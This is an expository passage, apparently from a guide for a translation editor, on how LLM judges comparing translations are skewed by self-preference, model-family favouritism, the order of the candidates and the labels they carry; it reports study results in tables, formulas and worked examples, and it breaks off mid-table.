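Tasks with a correct answer make it easier to tell whether a judge prefers its own work for good reason. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven models compare their own answers with those of seven others in mathematics, factual knowledge and programming, and looked at the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own solution to a mathematics problem, that solution was right about 97% of the time. But when its own solution was wrong, the model still chose that solution in 86% of cases. Both figures can be true because the model seldom got the problem wrong when a rival got it right.

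The second figure could reflect either bias or a gap in the model's knowledge. A model that has made a mistake probably lacks the knowledge to recognise it. Suppose Model Y misunderstands the verb *rechnete* and translates it as "counting on". When it later compares this with "expecting", it may not know which is better and choose more or less at random. It would then pick its own version about half the time, even without preferring its own work.

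Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, devised a control for this. They first find a comparison in which the judge's own text is the weaker one and record the probability that the judge chooses it. Then they replace it with a text by another model that is also weaker than the same rival, and ask again. The judge now faces an equally difficult choice with none of its own work in it. Self-preference is the difference:

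self-preference = probability of choosing its own weaker text − probability of choosing another model's weaker text

One of their tests used German–English translation, the editor's own language pair:

| Judge | Probability of choosing its own weaker translation | Self-preference after the control | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42.4% | 3.1 points | 690 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 3.1 points | 543 |
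| Gemma-2-9B | 23.3% | 8.1 points | 147 |

Llama had a 42% probability of choosing its own weaker translation and about a 39% probability of choosing another model's weaker translation. Most of the apparent self-preference was a general inability to pick the better translation. The remainder was small but statistically significant for all three judges.

Across all their tasks, including mathematics, programming and general instructions, Roytburg and colleagues attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty. About half of the individual results stayed significant. They also repeated the news-summary experiments that had helped establish self-recognition as an explanation. With the control, the effect reversed, and GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to choose their own weaker summaries than other models' weaker ones.

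The control's own weak point is deciding which translation is weaker. For the translations, the researchers relied on a majority vote of three other language models, taking both the data and the voting method from *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). *Beyond the Surface* checked such votes against people's judgements on 100 pairs of answers to general instructions, and the people agreed with the models on 74. Agreement could well be lower for translations of similar quality, and some of the "weaker" versions may have been the better ones.

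The control also can't detect a preference that benefits all models. If a judge favours the smooth, predictable prose that language models tend to write, it will favour another model's weak translation as well as its own, and the subtraction removes that preference from the result. This hardly matters when comparing models, but it may be the more important bias for the editor, because one of her four translations is by a human.

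A stronger judge may not solve the problem. In *Beyond the Surface*, self-preference fell sharply with size. The smallest Qwen2.5 model gave itself a win rate 41.7 points higher than the three-model vote did, while the gap for the 14-billion-parameter version was only 2.1 points. These figures are averages over all comparisons, and a strong model is often right to choose itself. The bias may be larger in the cases where it is wrong. After the control of Roytburg and colleagues was applied, Qwen2.5-72B still favoured its own wrong mathematics solutions by 20 points, though this result is based on only 20 cases. A strong judge may therefore be reliable on most of the editor's sentences but still prefer its own translations of the few it has misread.

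### Removing the traces

The wrapper is the easiest trace to remove. The translation prompt in M-GATE ends with "Reply with only the translation, no explanations", and the editor can give her models the same instruction. Some will still add a greeting or a comment, so she should check for extra text and delete it by hand or with a short program. She loses almost nothing by doing this if she keeps a record of what she deletes, since a note such as "*rechnen mit* could also mean 'reckon with'" may be useful to her later.

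Formatting takes more judgement. An editor can remove bold type and stray line breaks, but a paragraph break in a short story may be the author's. Punctuation is harder still, because it is part of what makes a translation good. For fluency, Gao and colleagues prompted the judge to look for punctuation that breaks the conventions of the target language. They also tested an extended version of their method with a separate question about such conventions, including quotation marks, dates, numbers and units. On 250 pairs, this raised the judges' agreement with people's overall verdicts slightly, from 63.2% to 64.8% for one judge and from 65.2% to 67.6% for the other. Making all punctuation uniform therefore hides some real differences in quality as well as a clue to origin.

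A reasonable compromise is to normalise only what her publisher would change anyway. If the house style requires single quotation marks and British spelling, she can apply both to all four translations before the judge sees them, since readers won't see the original punctuation and spelling. She should keep a dash that gives a sentence its rhythm, even if one of the models is known for using dashes.

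Changing the words is the most thorough way to disguise a text, but the least suitable for translations. Mahbub and Feng had another model replace just two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. When that answer was wrong and the rival's was correct, Kimi K2 chose the rival's 32.2% of the time, up from 28.8%, and Mistral Small 33.5%, up from 26.8%. People who compared 500 answers before and after the change saw no difference in quality. The judges also reacted more strongly to changes in their own answers than to similar changes in two other models' answers, which suggests that the synonyms disrupted recognition and did not merely make the answers worse.

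A judge comparing translations has to assess their exact words, which hardly matter in a reading-comprehension answer. In "The letter came when nobody was counting on it any longer", changing "came" to "arrived" and "counting" to "relying" would produce a different translation, and the synonyms might correct an error or introduce one.

Rewriting the answers completely has mixed results, even where the wording matters less. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both answers in the same "attractive" style. Self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the other model's answer so that both would be in the judge's style, but self-preference unexpectedly increased. They suggest that the judge, no longer able to go by style, chose the answer it agreed with.

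In translation, such agreement can come from reading the source the same way. A judge that reads *mit ihm rechnete* as "counted on it" will favour any version with that reading, even if the style is changed. The meaning has to stay visible because the judge must assess it. If the editor's judge and Model Y share a misreading, blinding won't protect her from it, but using a judge that reads German differently might.

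Rewriting could still help if the editor wants to know only whether the translations preserve the facts of a story. She could have a third model restate each translation in plain English and ask the judge to compare the restatements with the German. But she would have to check that the restatements were accurate, and she would learn nothing about style, so the method is a poor choice for a short story.

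### Judges from other model families

The simplest way to avoid self-preference is to choose a judge that made none of the translations. Gao and colleagues advise against using a judge from the same family as the system it assesses, and Mahbub and Feng recommend that no model judge its own work. In a September 2026 study of answers to general prompts, not translations, Awuni and colleagues tested whether excluding the exact model is enough or whether related models also favour its output.

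The researchers used four families of open models: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. For 194 prompts, a judge from each family compared every pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgements. No judge evaluated its own answers. They counted a win as 1 and a tie as a half, and averaged the scores over the two orders.

Comparing the support a judge gives its own family's answers with the support it gives other families' answers mixes favouritism with quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 0.620 and the other families' an average of 0.460, an apparent bias of 16 points. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 0.497 and the others' 0.501, so it seemed impartial. But Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest, so differences in quality affected both comparisons.

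The better comparison keeps the answers the same and changes the judge:

| Answers by | Support from the judge of the same family | Average support from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 3.4 points |
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 7.6 points |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 8.4 points |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | 7.6 points |

The differences are calculated from unrounded figures. Yi's judge was as partial to its own family as Qwen's. It gave the Yi family slightly less than half the support, but the other judges gave that family even less. The average difference was 6.7 points.

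The researchers then checked whether translation quality could explain the remaining family effect. Two human annotators agreed on a verdict for 248 comparisons, and controlling for that verdict did not reduce the effect. The annotators often disagreed on other comparisons, so the check may have missed small differences in quality. Overall, the result still has stronger controls than most work on self-preference.

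Awuni and colleagues also found support for familiarity as an explanation. They calculated how predictable each answer was to each judge. Judges assigned an average probability of about 50% to the tokens of answers from their own family, against about 25% for answers from other families. In a regression that included measures of quality, style and length, adding predictability reduced the family effect by 61%. They present this as a description, not proof of cause, because whatever makes a text predictable to a judge may also lead the judge to favour it in other ways.

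If the same holds for translation, the editor should choose a judge from outside the families of X, Y and Z. But when those three models come from the companies with the strongest systems, an outside judge may know less German and so make more errors. A gain of a few points in impartiality probably would not make up for missing a mistranslated verb.

The alternative is a panel with one judge from each family. Every model then has one partial judge and several impartial ones, so the advantages roughly balance. In M-GATE, averaging three judges from different companies reduced the extra credit for a judge's own company to about 0.01 points on the five-point scale. But the panel must be balanced. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's composition altered 18.5% of the pairwise outcomes compared with a panel that represented all families equally. The editor could also use their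 calculation. She would have X, Y and Z each judge all her sentences, then compare the support each model's translations got from that model with the support they got from the other two.

A panel of this kind still puts the human translator at a disadvantage, because X, Y and Z each have one related judge and the human has none. The judges may also all favour machine translations, like the models in the study by Ferstler and colleagues, and adding more models would not correct this. To find out whether her judges do, the editor needs people who read both languages to judge some of the same sentences, also without being told who translated them.

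## How the order of the translations changes the verdict

The judge can still see the order of the translations when their origins are hidden. If the editor asks her judge to compare Model X's "The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore" with Model Y's "The letter came when nobody was counting on it any longer", one of them has to come first. She can check whether this matters by sending the prompt again with the two translations swapped. If X wins both times, the order did not decide the result. If whichever translation comes first wins both times, the judge's verdict followed the order and doesn't show which translation is better.

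Position bias is a tendency to favour a slot regardless of which translation is in it. One pair is not enough to establish it, because the judge might have changed its answer by chance, so the editor needs to swap the order of many pairs and count the results.

### Measuring position bias

Suppose she has 100 pairs of translations by X and Y and gets a verdict on each pair in both orders. Leaving ties aside, each pair can turn out in four ways:

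| Winner when X comes first | Winner when Y comes first | What won | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | X, in both orders | 40 |
| Y | Y | Y, in both orders | 30 |
| X | Y | the first slot, in both orders | 24 |
| Y | X | the second slot, in both orders | 6 |

Researchers summarise such results with several measures. Position consistency is the share of pairs in which the swap makes no difference:

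position consistency = pairs with the same winner in both orders ÷ all pairs = 70 ÷ 100 = 70%

The first-slot rate is the share of all verdicts that go to the translation in the first slot. Each of the 70 consistent pairs gives the first slot one verdict out of two, and the 24 pairs in which the first slot always won give it two each:

first-slot rate = verdicts for the first slot ÷ all verdicts = (70 + 48) ÷ 200 = 59%

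An inconsistency score also works with more than two translations and more than two orders. It counts how many different winners each source text has across the orders and takes the average. Here 70 pairs have one winner and 30 have two:

inconsistency = (70 × 1 + 30 × 2) ÷ 100 = 1.30

The best possible score is 1 and the worst is the number of orders tried. With two translations in two orders, the score equals 2 minus the position consistency.

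Position consistency and the first-slot rate answer different questions. If the 30 inconsistent pairs had divided 15 to 15, position consistency would still be 70%, but the first-slot rate would be exactly 50%. Such a judge changes its mind a lot without favouring either slot. The two measures are connected as follows:

first-slot rate = 50% + (share of pairs the first slot always won − share the second slot always won) ÷ 2

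Neither measure shows whether a judge is reliable in the ordinary sense of giving the same answer to the same prompt. A judge that always picked the first slot would be perfectly reliable in this sense but have a position consistency of zero. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports a milder real case. It measures position bias as the distance between the first-slot rate and one half. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time. It also had the largest position bias of the 21 judges tested, 0.192, which means it chose one slot about 69% of the time if there were no ties. An editor who checked this judge by sending the same prompt three times would not have detected the bias.

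The repeat test is still useful as a baseline. If a judge changes 5% of its verdicts when given the same prompt again and 30% when the order changes, most of the 30% is due to order. If the two figures are about equal, the changes are mostly random and order has little effect.

### Three ways of asking for the best translation

*TransEvalnia* (Sproat, Zhao and Jones, 2025) tested whether a different procedure can make a judge of translations less sensitive to their order. The judges were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B, both from 2024 and well behind current models. They assessed accuracy, terminology, grammar and fluency, suitability for the readers, and invented or missing content.

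In the one-step procedure, the judge receives the source text and all the translations in one prompt, assesses each translation and names the best. In the two-step procedure, it first assesses each translation in a separate prompt that leaves out the others. It then receives all the translations with their assessments in a final prompt and names the best.

The interleaved procedure adds a step in between, in which the model rearranges the assessments by topic. One example in the paper is a news sentence about a television network that came second with 3.26 million viewers, which one Japanese translation turns into 32,600. After interleaving, the note about the wrong number is next to the note that the other translation has the number right, and the comments on terminology alternate in the same way. For the editor's four translations, the procedure would take six prompts instead of one.

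These are the inconsistency scores, with 1 as the best possible:

| Texts | Orders tried | Sonnet, one-step | Sonnet, two-step | Sonnet, interleaved | Qwen, one-step | Qwen, two-step | Qwen, interleaved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proverbs and news, English–Japanese | 3 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 1.54 | 1.78 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| 100 haiku, Japanese–English | 3 | 1.85 | 1.47 | 1.29 | 1.93 | 1.42 | 1.54 |
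| 1,065 haiku, Japanese–English | 3 | – | – | – | 1.80 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Difficult sentences, English–Japanese | 2 | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 1.13 | 1.09 | 1.15 |
| WMT 2021, English–Japanese | 2 | 1.38 | 1.18 | 1.15 | 1.26 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| WMT 2021, Japanese–English | 2 | – | – | – | 1.31 | 1.16 | 1.18 |
| WMT 2022, English–Russian | 2 | – | – | – | 1.22 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| WMT 2023, Chinese–English | 2 | – | – | – | 1.20 | 1.13 | 1.11 |
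| WMT 2023, English–German | 2 | – | – | – | 1.21 | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| WMT 2024, English–Spanish | 2 | – | – | – | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.14 |

In the rows with two orders, Sonnet's 1.38 means that it changed its verdict on 38% of the pairs when the order changed. A judge that tossed a coin would score 1.50. In the rows with three orders, the score can reach 3. Sonnet's 1.87 on proverbs and news means that between 43% and 87% of the texts had more than one winner, depending on how many had three. A judge that picked at random among the five translations of each text would score about 2.4.

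Assessing the translations separately brought most of the improvement. Interleaving usually helped a little more, but Qwen was more consistent with the two-step procedure in four of its ten tests. Sproat and colleagues also asked Qwen to choose the best translation without any assessment. Its answers were less consistent than with the one-step procedure on five of the six WMT sets, but they agreed with human rankings about as well.

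The set of difficult sentences shows the direction of the bias most clearly. Its 47 pairs come from ten English sentences, and in the original order the translation that human experts preferred always comes first. With the one-step procedure, Sonnet chose that translation in 20 pairs when it stood first and in 35 when it stood second. The inconsistency of 1.32 corresponds to 15 changed verdicts, which equals the difference between those two counts, so every changed verdict must have favoured whichever translation stood second. With the interleaved procedure, Sonnet chose the better translation 28 times in each order and changed only two verdicts.

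On the WMT 2021 set, by contrast, a comparison of accuracy in the two orders would have missed the problem entirely. Sonnet's one-step verdicts matched the human ranking in 307 of 500 pairs in one order and 301 in the other, and yet about 190 verdicts changed. The better translation came first in about half of these pairs, so a preference for one slot produced as many lucky verdicts as unlucky ones. The published figures make it possible to work out, to within a few pairs, what lay behind them:

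| Sonnet's verdicts on 500 English–Japanese pairs | One-step | Interleaved |
|---|---|---|
| Better translation wins in both orders | 209 | 270 |
| Worse translation wins in both orders | 101 | 155 |
| Winner changes with the order | 190 | 75 |

Interleaving removed 115 changes of verdict, but only slightly more than half of them became correct verdicts. The rest became errors that the judge made in both orders. An editor can see from a changed verdict that the judge is unsure, but has no such sign when the judge is consistently wrong. A low inconsistency score is therefore evidence only that the judge is consistent.

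### Scoring each translation alone

Sproat and colleagues also tried pointwise judging, which avoids position bias. The judge scored each translation from 1 to 5 on the same qualities, and the translation with the higher average won.

The paper concludes that this method ranks translations less well, but some of its tests support this more than others. On the difficult sentences, Sonnet picked the better translation in 45% of pairs when using marks, against 60% with the interleaved procedure, and Qwen picked it in only 28% when using marks. On English–German, Qwen reached 66% with marks and 71% with interleaved verdicts. But on the other two sets where Sonnet was tested both ways, it did about as well with marks (61% for English–Japanese and 74% for English–Spanish) as with direct comparisons. For Japanese–English, Qwen did at least as well with marks as with comparisons made after written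 assessments.

Tied marks and the lack of a direct comparison probably explain the weaker results. If the judge reads "counting on it" alone, it may find no fault with it, whereas seeing "expecting it" alongside draws attention to the word on which they differ. Separate marks may be good enough when translations differ a lot in quality, but this editor's are close, so she would lose more by giving up the comparison.

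### One criterion at a time

Gao and colleagues, whose Chinese translations served earlier to measure self-preference, also swapped the order of their pairs. Seven judges from 2024 and early 2025 compared two translations for faithfulness, for fluency and for consistency of style, in a separate prompt each time, and could also call them equal. For English–Chinese, position consistency was as follows:

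| Judge | Faithfulness | Fluency | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.5% | 81.0% | 71.0% |
| QwQ-32B | 65.5% | 70.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.5% | 67.5% | 70.5% |
| Mistral Large | 61.0% | 65.0% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 65.5% | 61.5% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 72.0% | 55.0% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 71.5% | 51.5% |
| Average | 65.6% | 67.4% | 65.6% |

About a third of the verdicts changed with the order of the translations. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, the two models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, were the most consistent on average.

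The judges didn't all favour the same slot. When they compared style, GPT-4o gave 70% of its verdicts to the first slot, while Qwen2.5-72B gave 64% to the second. Mistral Large split its verdicts almost equally, 49.3% to 49.5%, but still changed 29% of them when the order was reversed, like the hypothetical judge whose changes split 15 to 15. The editor therefore can't avoid the bias by choosing a particular slot for a translation, or correct for one judge's bias by using what she knows about another's.

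Gemini's 72% consistency for faithfulness is less impressive than it looks because Gemini called the translations equally faithful in about 65% of its verdicts, and the formula counts a repeated tie as consistent. A judge that always answered "equal" would score 100%. Where the human annotators saw a difference in faithfulness, Gemini agreed with them in only 34.9% of pairs.

Gao and colleagues then combined the three criteria into one overall verdict. The translation that wins on more criteria wins overall, and faithfulness decides if the count is level, followed by fluency and then style. They compared agreement with human annotators in the original order and after a swap:

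| DeepSeek-R1's agreement with people | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| Fluency | 68.7% | 59.0% |
| Style | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| Combined verdict | 65.3% | 65.9% |

QwQ-32B showed the same pattern, with a combined agreement rate of 65.3% before the swap and 64.6% after it. The researchers conclude that combining criteria partly offsets the effect of the swap, which is plausible because two criteria can outvote a third that changed. However, the combined verdicts had a position consistency of only 76.5%, so nearly a quarter of them still changed, and the overall rate stayed stable because gains and losses in agreement largely cancelled out. Voting across criteria would also do little to correct a judge such as GPT-4o, which leaned towards the first slot on all three.

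Models built to rank translations have the same weakness. MT-Ranker is a trained model that reads a source text and two translations and outputs which is better. In the swap test by Gao and colleagues, its largest version's agreement with people fell from 61.6% to 41.9%. The paper presents the test as English–Chinese, but elsewhere it gives 61.6% as MT-Ranker's result for Russian–Chinese and 60.7% for English–Chinese, so the 61.6% and 41.9% may come from different data.

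A slot preference alone also can't explain a fall of that size, because position bias lowers agreement after a swap only if the better translations were mostly in the favoured slot to begin with. In Sproat and colleagues' results, MT-Ranker dropped from 72% to 47% after the swap on the difficult sentences, where the better translation always came first. On WMT 2021 English–Japanese, where the better translation came first about half the time, it dropped only from 62% to 60%, even though it changed 23% of its verdicts. The large fall in the Chinese test therefore shows that MT-Ranker is sensitive to order, but the size of the fall depends partly on how the test set was arranged.

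### Newer judges

No study of comparable detail covers translation with models from 2026, so the evidence on newer judges comes from other tasks. Norman and colleagues tested 21 models from nine providers in March and April 2026. To measure position bias, they had each judge compare pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a widely used English benchmark of chat responses, in both orders. A selection of the results, from least to most biased:

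| Judge | Position bias (0 is none, 0.5 the maximum) |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.002 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.004 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.004 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.013 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.038 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4o | 0.045 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.083 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.094 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.125 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.192 |

Several of these judges had almost no preference for a slot, but newer or larger models were not reliably less biased. GPT-5.4 was more biased than both its own smaller version and the much older GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was far more biased than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The authors had predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, which can reason at length before answering, would all stay below 0.05, but only Gemini did. They had switched reasoning off to keep the judges comparable, so the result is not evidence against the idea that reasoning reduces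 the bias.

The figures also reflect more than slot preference. Llama 3.3 70B had a bias of 0.057. Without ties, at least 11.4% of its verdicts would have to change with the order to produce that bias, but the measured share was 7.7%. Ties could account for the gap. If a judge calls a fifth of all pairs equal and divides the rest evenly, the first slot wins 40% of the time, which counts as a bias of 0.1. The two numbers may also come from different runs.

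Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, used a task that resembles the editor's more closely, because the judges compared different summaries of the same news article. As with translations of the same sentence, the versions share most of their content. Three judges saw 1,000 pairs in both orders:

| Judge | First slot won both times | Second slot won both times | Tie in one order only |
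|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the second summary in both orders for 79% of the pairs, although it had a bias of only 0.041 in the tests by Norman and colleagues. The two studies used different texts and prompts. Zhang and colleagues told the judges to answer with only a single letter, whereas Norman and colleagues recorded the judges' reasons along with their verdicts. The missing explanation may explain the difference in bias, since Qwen was also less consistent on translations when it didn't assess them first. An editor has to measure position bias with her own prompt and texts, because it evidently isn't fixed for a given model. About 100 pairs in both orders would have been more than enough to expose a bias like Haiku's.

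### Separating preference from order

Zhang and colleagues also give a simple formula for what the order does to a verdict. They describe a judge's choice by its odds, meaning the probability of choosing one text divided by the probability of choosing the other. Position bias multiplies the odds in favour of whatever stands in the preferred slot by a fixed factor. In logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, this becomes:

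log-odds for X when X comes first = 2θ + 2β

log-odds for X when X comes second = 2θ − 2β

Here θ stands for how much the judge prefers X on its merits and β for how much it favours the first slot. If the editor has only one order, she sees the sum of the two and can't tell a good translation from a lucky position. With both orders she can add the equations to find θ and subtract them to find β:

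θ = (log-odds when first + log-odds when second) ÷ 4

β = (log-odds when first − log-odds when second) ÷ 4

Suppose the judge picks Model X's translation 80% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Those are odds of 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Without any effect of order, the odds would be 2 to 1, so the judge would pick Model X's translation 67% of the time. Coming first doubles those odds, and coming second halves them.

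A single verdict doesn't reveal a probability, so the estimate requires many swapped pairs. In the summary experiment, β was −0.11 for DeepSeek, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −2.35 for Claude Haiku. A negative β means the judge favours the second slot. For two equally good summaries, these values correspond to odds of about 1.2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 110 to 1 in favour of the second.

The formula assumes that a judge's bias is the same for every pair. The two very different results for Haiku show that this is a simplification, but the formula still explains well why bias can matter a lot for some translations and hardly at all for others.

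### When order matters most

According to the formula, a slot can reverse a verdict only if its effect is stronger than the judge's preference between the texts. With a factor of 3, roughly that of GPT-4o-mini, the better slot triples a translation's odds of winning and the worse slot divides them by 3. If the judge prefers a translation by 2 to 1, the odds become 6 to 1 in its favour in the better slot, but 3 to 2 against it in the worse one. If the judge prefers it by 10 to 1, it remains the favourite in both slots, at 30 to 1 and about 3 to 1. Order should therefore change the verdict mainly in close comparisons, such as the editor's.

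Some judges also change their verdicts more often on harder questions, because a judge that cannot tell which answer is right has little preference to outweigh the effect of order. Norman and colleagues repeated the swap test on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in which one answer is objectively correct. The median share of changed verdicts was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B it rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, and for GPT-4o-mini from 12.7% to 38.0%. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two best judges in the study, changed their verdicts less often on the harder set, perhaps because they could work out the right answer. The effect of order therefore probably depends on how hard a pair is for the particular judge.

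The evidence from translation is less tidy. Gao and colleagues called a pair easy if all three human annotators gave the same verdict and hard if only two did. The average position consistency of their seven judges was:

| | Easy pairs | Hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| English–Chinese, faithfulness | 64% | 69% |
| English–Chinese, fluency | 70% | 59% |
| English–Chinese, style | 67% | 61% |
| Russian–Chinese, faithfulness | 69% | 66% |
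| Russian–Chinese, fluency | 68% | 74% |
| Russian–Chinese, style | 66% | 67% |

The right-hand column is higher in half of the rows, whereas it should be lower in all of them if order mattered most in difficult cases. The researchers conclude that difficulty and position bias are partly separate problems. This conclusion calls for caution because the hard groups were small, apparently only a few dozen pairs each, and because disagreement among people is an indirect measure of how close a pair is for a model. Annotators may differ over whether a formal or a casual tone suits a text, while the judge consistently picks the same translation. Annotators may also all agree that two translations are equally fluent, in which case the pair counts as easy even though it is as close as a pair can be. The result is a reason not to limit order swapping to sentences on which human readers disagree.

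Sproat and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which found that judges became more sensitive to order as the number of answers grew, especially with three or four. The scores in *TransEvalnia* don't show whether this holds for translation, because the comparisons with more than two translations also used more orders, which gives the winner more chances to change.

A list also makes the bias harder to describe. A judge comparing two translations can favour only the first or the second, but with four it might favour the first and the last, or neglect the third, and swapping two translations once would not reveal this. The editor would need to know how often each slot wins. With an unbiased judge, this should be about 25% of the time if every translation has appeared in every slot equally often.

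### Why order can affect a verdict at all

Unlike a person, who can look back and forth between two translations, a language model processes the prompt in a way that makes their order matter. Sproat and colleagues, following Wang and colleagues, attribute this to two features of the model's design.

One cause is causal masking. The model turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context, using attention to draw in information from other tokens. In most language models, a token can draw only on tokens that come before it. The model therefore processes the first translation in the editor's prompt, "The letter arrived when no one was expecting it anymore", without any information about the second, "The letter came when nobody was counting on it any longer". When it processes the second, it can use information from the first. The contrast between "expecting"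 and "counting" can therefore affect the numbers for "counting" but not those for "expecting". If the editor swaps the translations, the reverse is true.

The other feature is position encoding. A model needs information about each token's position to distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog". Many models provide it by making attention depend on the distance between two tokens. When the judge begins its answer at the end of the prompt, the second translation is closer than the first, so the same words can affect the verdict differently depending on which translation they appear in.

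In a standard transformer language model, the order of the translations can affect the verdict only through the attention mask, the position encoding or both. If every token could attend to every other and both translations had equivalent positions, swapping the translations would leave the calculation unchanged, so the verdict could not depend on which came first.

This explains how a bias is possible, but not which slot it favours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaned towards the second slot on the difficult Japanese sentences and GPT-4o towards the first on the Chinese ones, although both presumably share this basic design. Training must determine how a model uses the difference. In all of these studies, the first translation also carried the first letter or number, so part of the apparent preference for a slot may be a preference for its label.

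Sproat and colleagues suggest that interleaving helps because it spreads the comments on each translation across the prompt, so that neither set is all near the end or all far from it. Their figures give this only modest support. On WMT 2021 English–Japanese, the share of Sonnet's verdicts that changed with the order fell from 38% to 18% when it assessed the translations separately, even though the assessments still appeared one after the other in the prompt. Interleaving them lowered the share by only three more points. The larger drop may have occurred simply because an assessment that Sonnet writes before seeing the other translation cannot depend on the order, and if it names a clear error, the final comparison is no longer close.

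## How letters, numbers and names used as labels change the verdict

Part of what looks like position bias may be label bias, a tendency to favour a label whatever it is attached to.

A letter doesn't reveal who made a translation, but it can still bias the verdict because the judge has to write it to give its answer. Suppose the judge has written "The best version is Translation". The probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token depend on the translations, but also on how often each letter followed similar words in the judge's training data. If "B" is a more common continuation than "D", the translation labelled B has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

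Letters and numbers also suggest a rank. A is the top school grade and 1 means first place, while "Version 2" might sound like an improved draft. No published study seems to have measured label bias with translations, so the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, comparisons of other texts and the ranking of search results.

### Separating the label from the slot

Suppose the editor compares translations by Models X and Y and sends each pair in both orders, always calling the first translation A. Model X's version is then either first and called A or second and called B. To separate the two influences, she needs two more prompts per pair, in which the translation labelled B comes first. These invented figures give the share of verdicts that X wins in each arrangement:

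| | X labelled A | X labelled B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| X in the first slot | 74% | 62% | 68% |
| X in the second slot | 58% | 46% | 52% |
| Average | 66% | 54% | 60% |

Putting X in the first slot adds 68 − 52 = 16 percentage points, and labelling it A adds 66 − 54 = 12. With only the usual two prompts, the editor would have seen 74% and 46% and attributed the whole 28-point difference to order. The table also lets her check whether the two effects add up. Here they do, because the letter adds 12 points in both rows. If it added 20 points in one row and 4 in the other, the averages would hide that the letter matters more in one slot.

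The two biases can also offset each other. If the same judge favoured the first slot by 16 points but the letter B by 12, X would win 62% of the time when it came first and was labelled A, and 58% when it came second and was labelled B. Order would seem to have almost no effect, and the editor would discover the judge's preference for the first slot only when she changed the labels.

A simpler check uses two copies of the same translation. The editor sends them once labelled A and B and once labelled B and A, and doesn't allow a tie. A judge that picks A both times is choosing by the letter, and one that picks the first copy both times is choosing by position. The editor would need to repeat this with many sentences. The result would show the biases at their strongest, because the texts give the judge no reason to prefer either copy.

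Wei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Selection Biases*, separated labels from slots in this way on six multiple-choice tests, using six models from 2023. They asked each question twice and counted how often the chosen answer changed. In one experiment they left the answers in place and reversed the letters. In another they reversed the order but let each answer keep its letter. In a third they reversed the answers and left the letters in place, which is the usual swap. Winogrande, a test of common sense with two possible answers per question, comes closest to pairwise judging:

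| Model | Only the letters change | Only the order changes | Usual swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 | 23.9% | 10.3% | 34.6% |
| Gemini Pro | 15.1% | 45.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 29.8% | 40.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.3% | 96.6% | 100% |
| Llama 2 13B | 88.7% | 3.8% | 99.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.3% | 20.1% | 100% |

The smallest of the three Llama models nearly always chose the same slot, while the other two nearly always chose the same letter. The usual swap alone does not distinguish these faults. All three models got fewer than half the answers right, so they probably had little else to base their choices on.

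Order changed the answers of PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 more often than letters did in 17 of the 18 combinations of model and test. The exception was PaLM 2 on Winogrande. The Llama models showed no consistent pattern across the six tests.

### The dispute over multiple-choice tests

In an earlier and better-known study, *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had attributed the bias to the letters. They tested 20 models and found that accuracy depended heavily on the position of the correct answers. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four answers per question, Llama 30B scored 53.1% in the original arrangement, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D.

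To find the cause, the researchers measured how evenly a model performed across the letters. They calculated the share of questions it answered correctly when the right answer was A, then when it was B, and so on, and took the standard deviation of these shares. A model with no preference would score close to 0. They then changed the labels, with these results for GPT-3.5:

| Labels | Unevenness on MMLU | Accuracy on MMLU | Unevenness on ARC | Accuracy on ARC |
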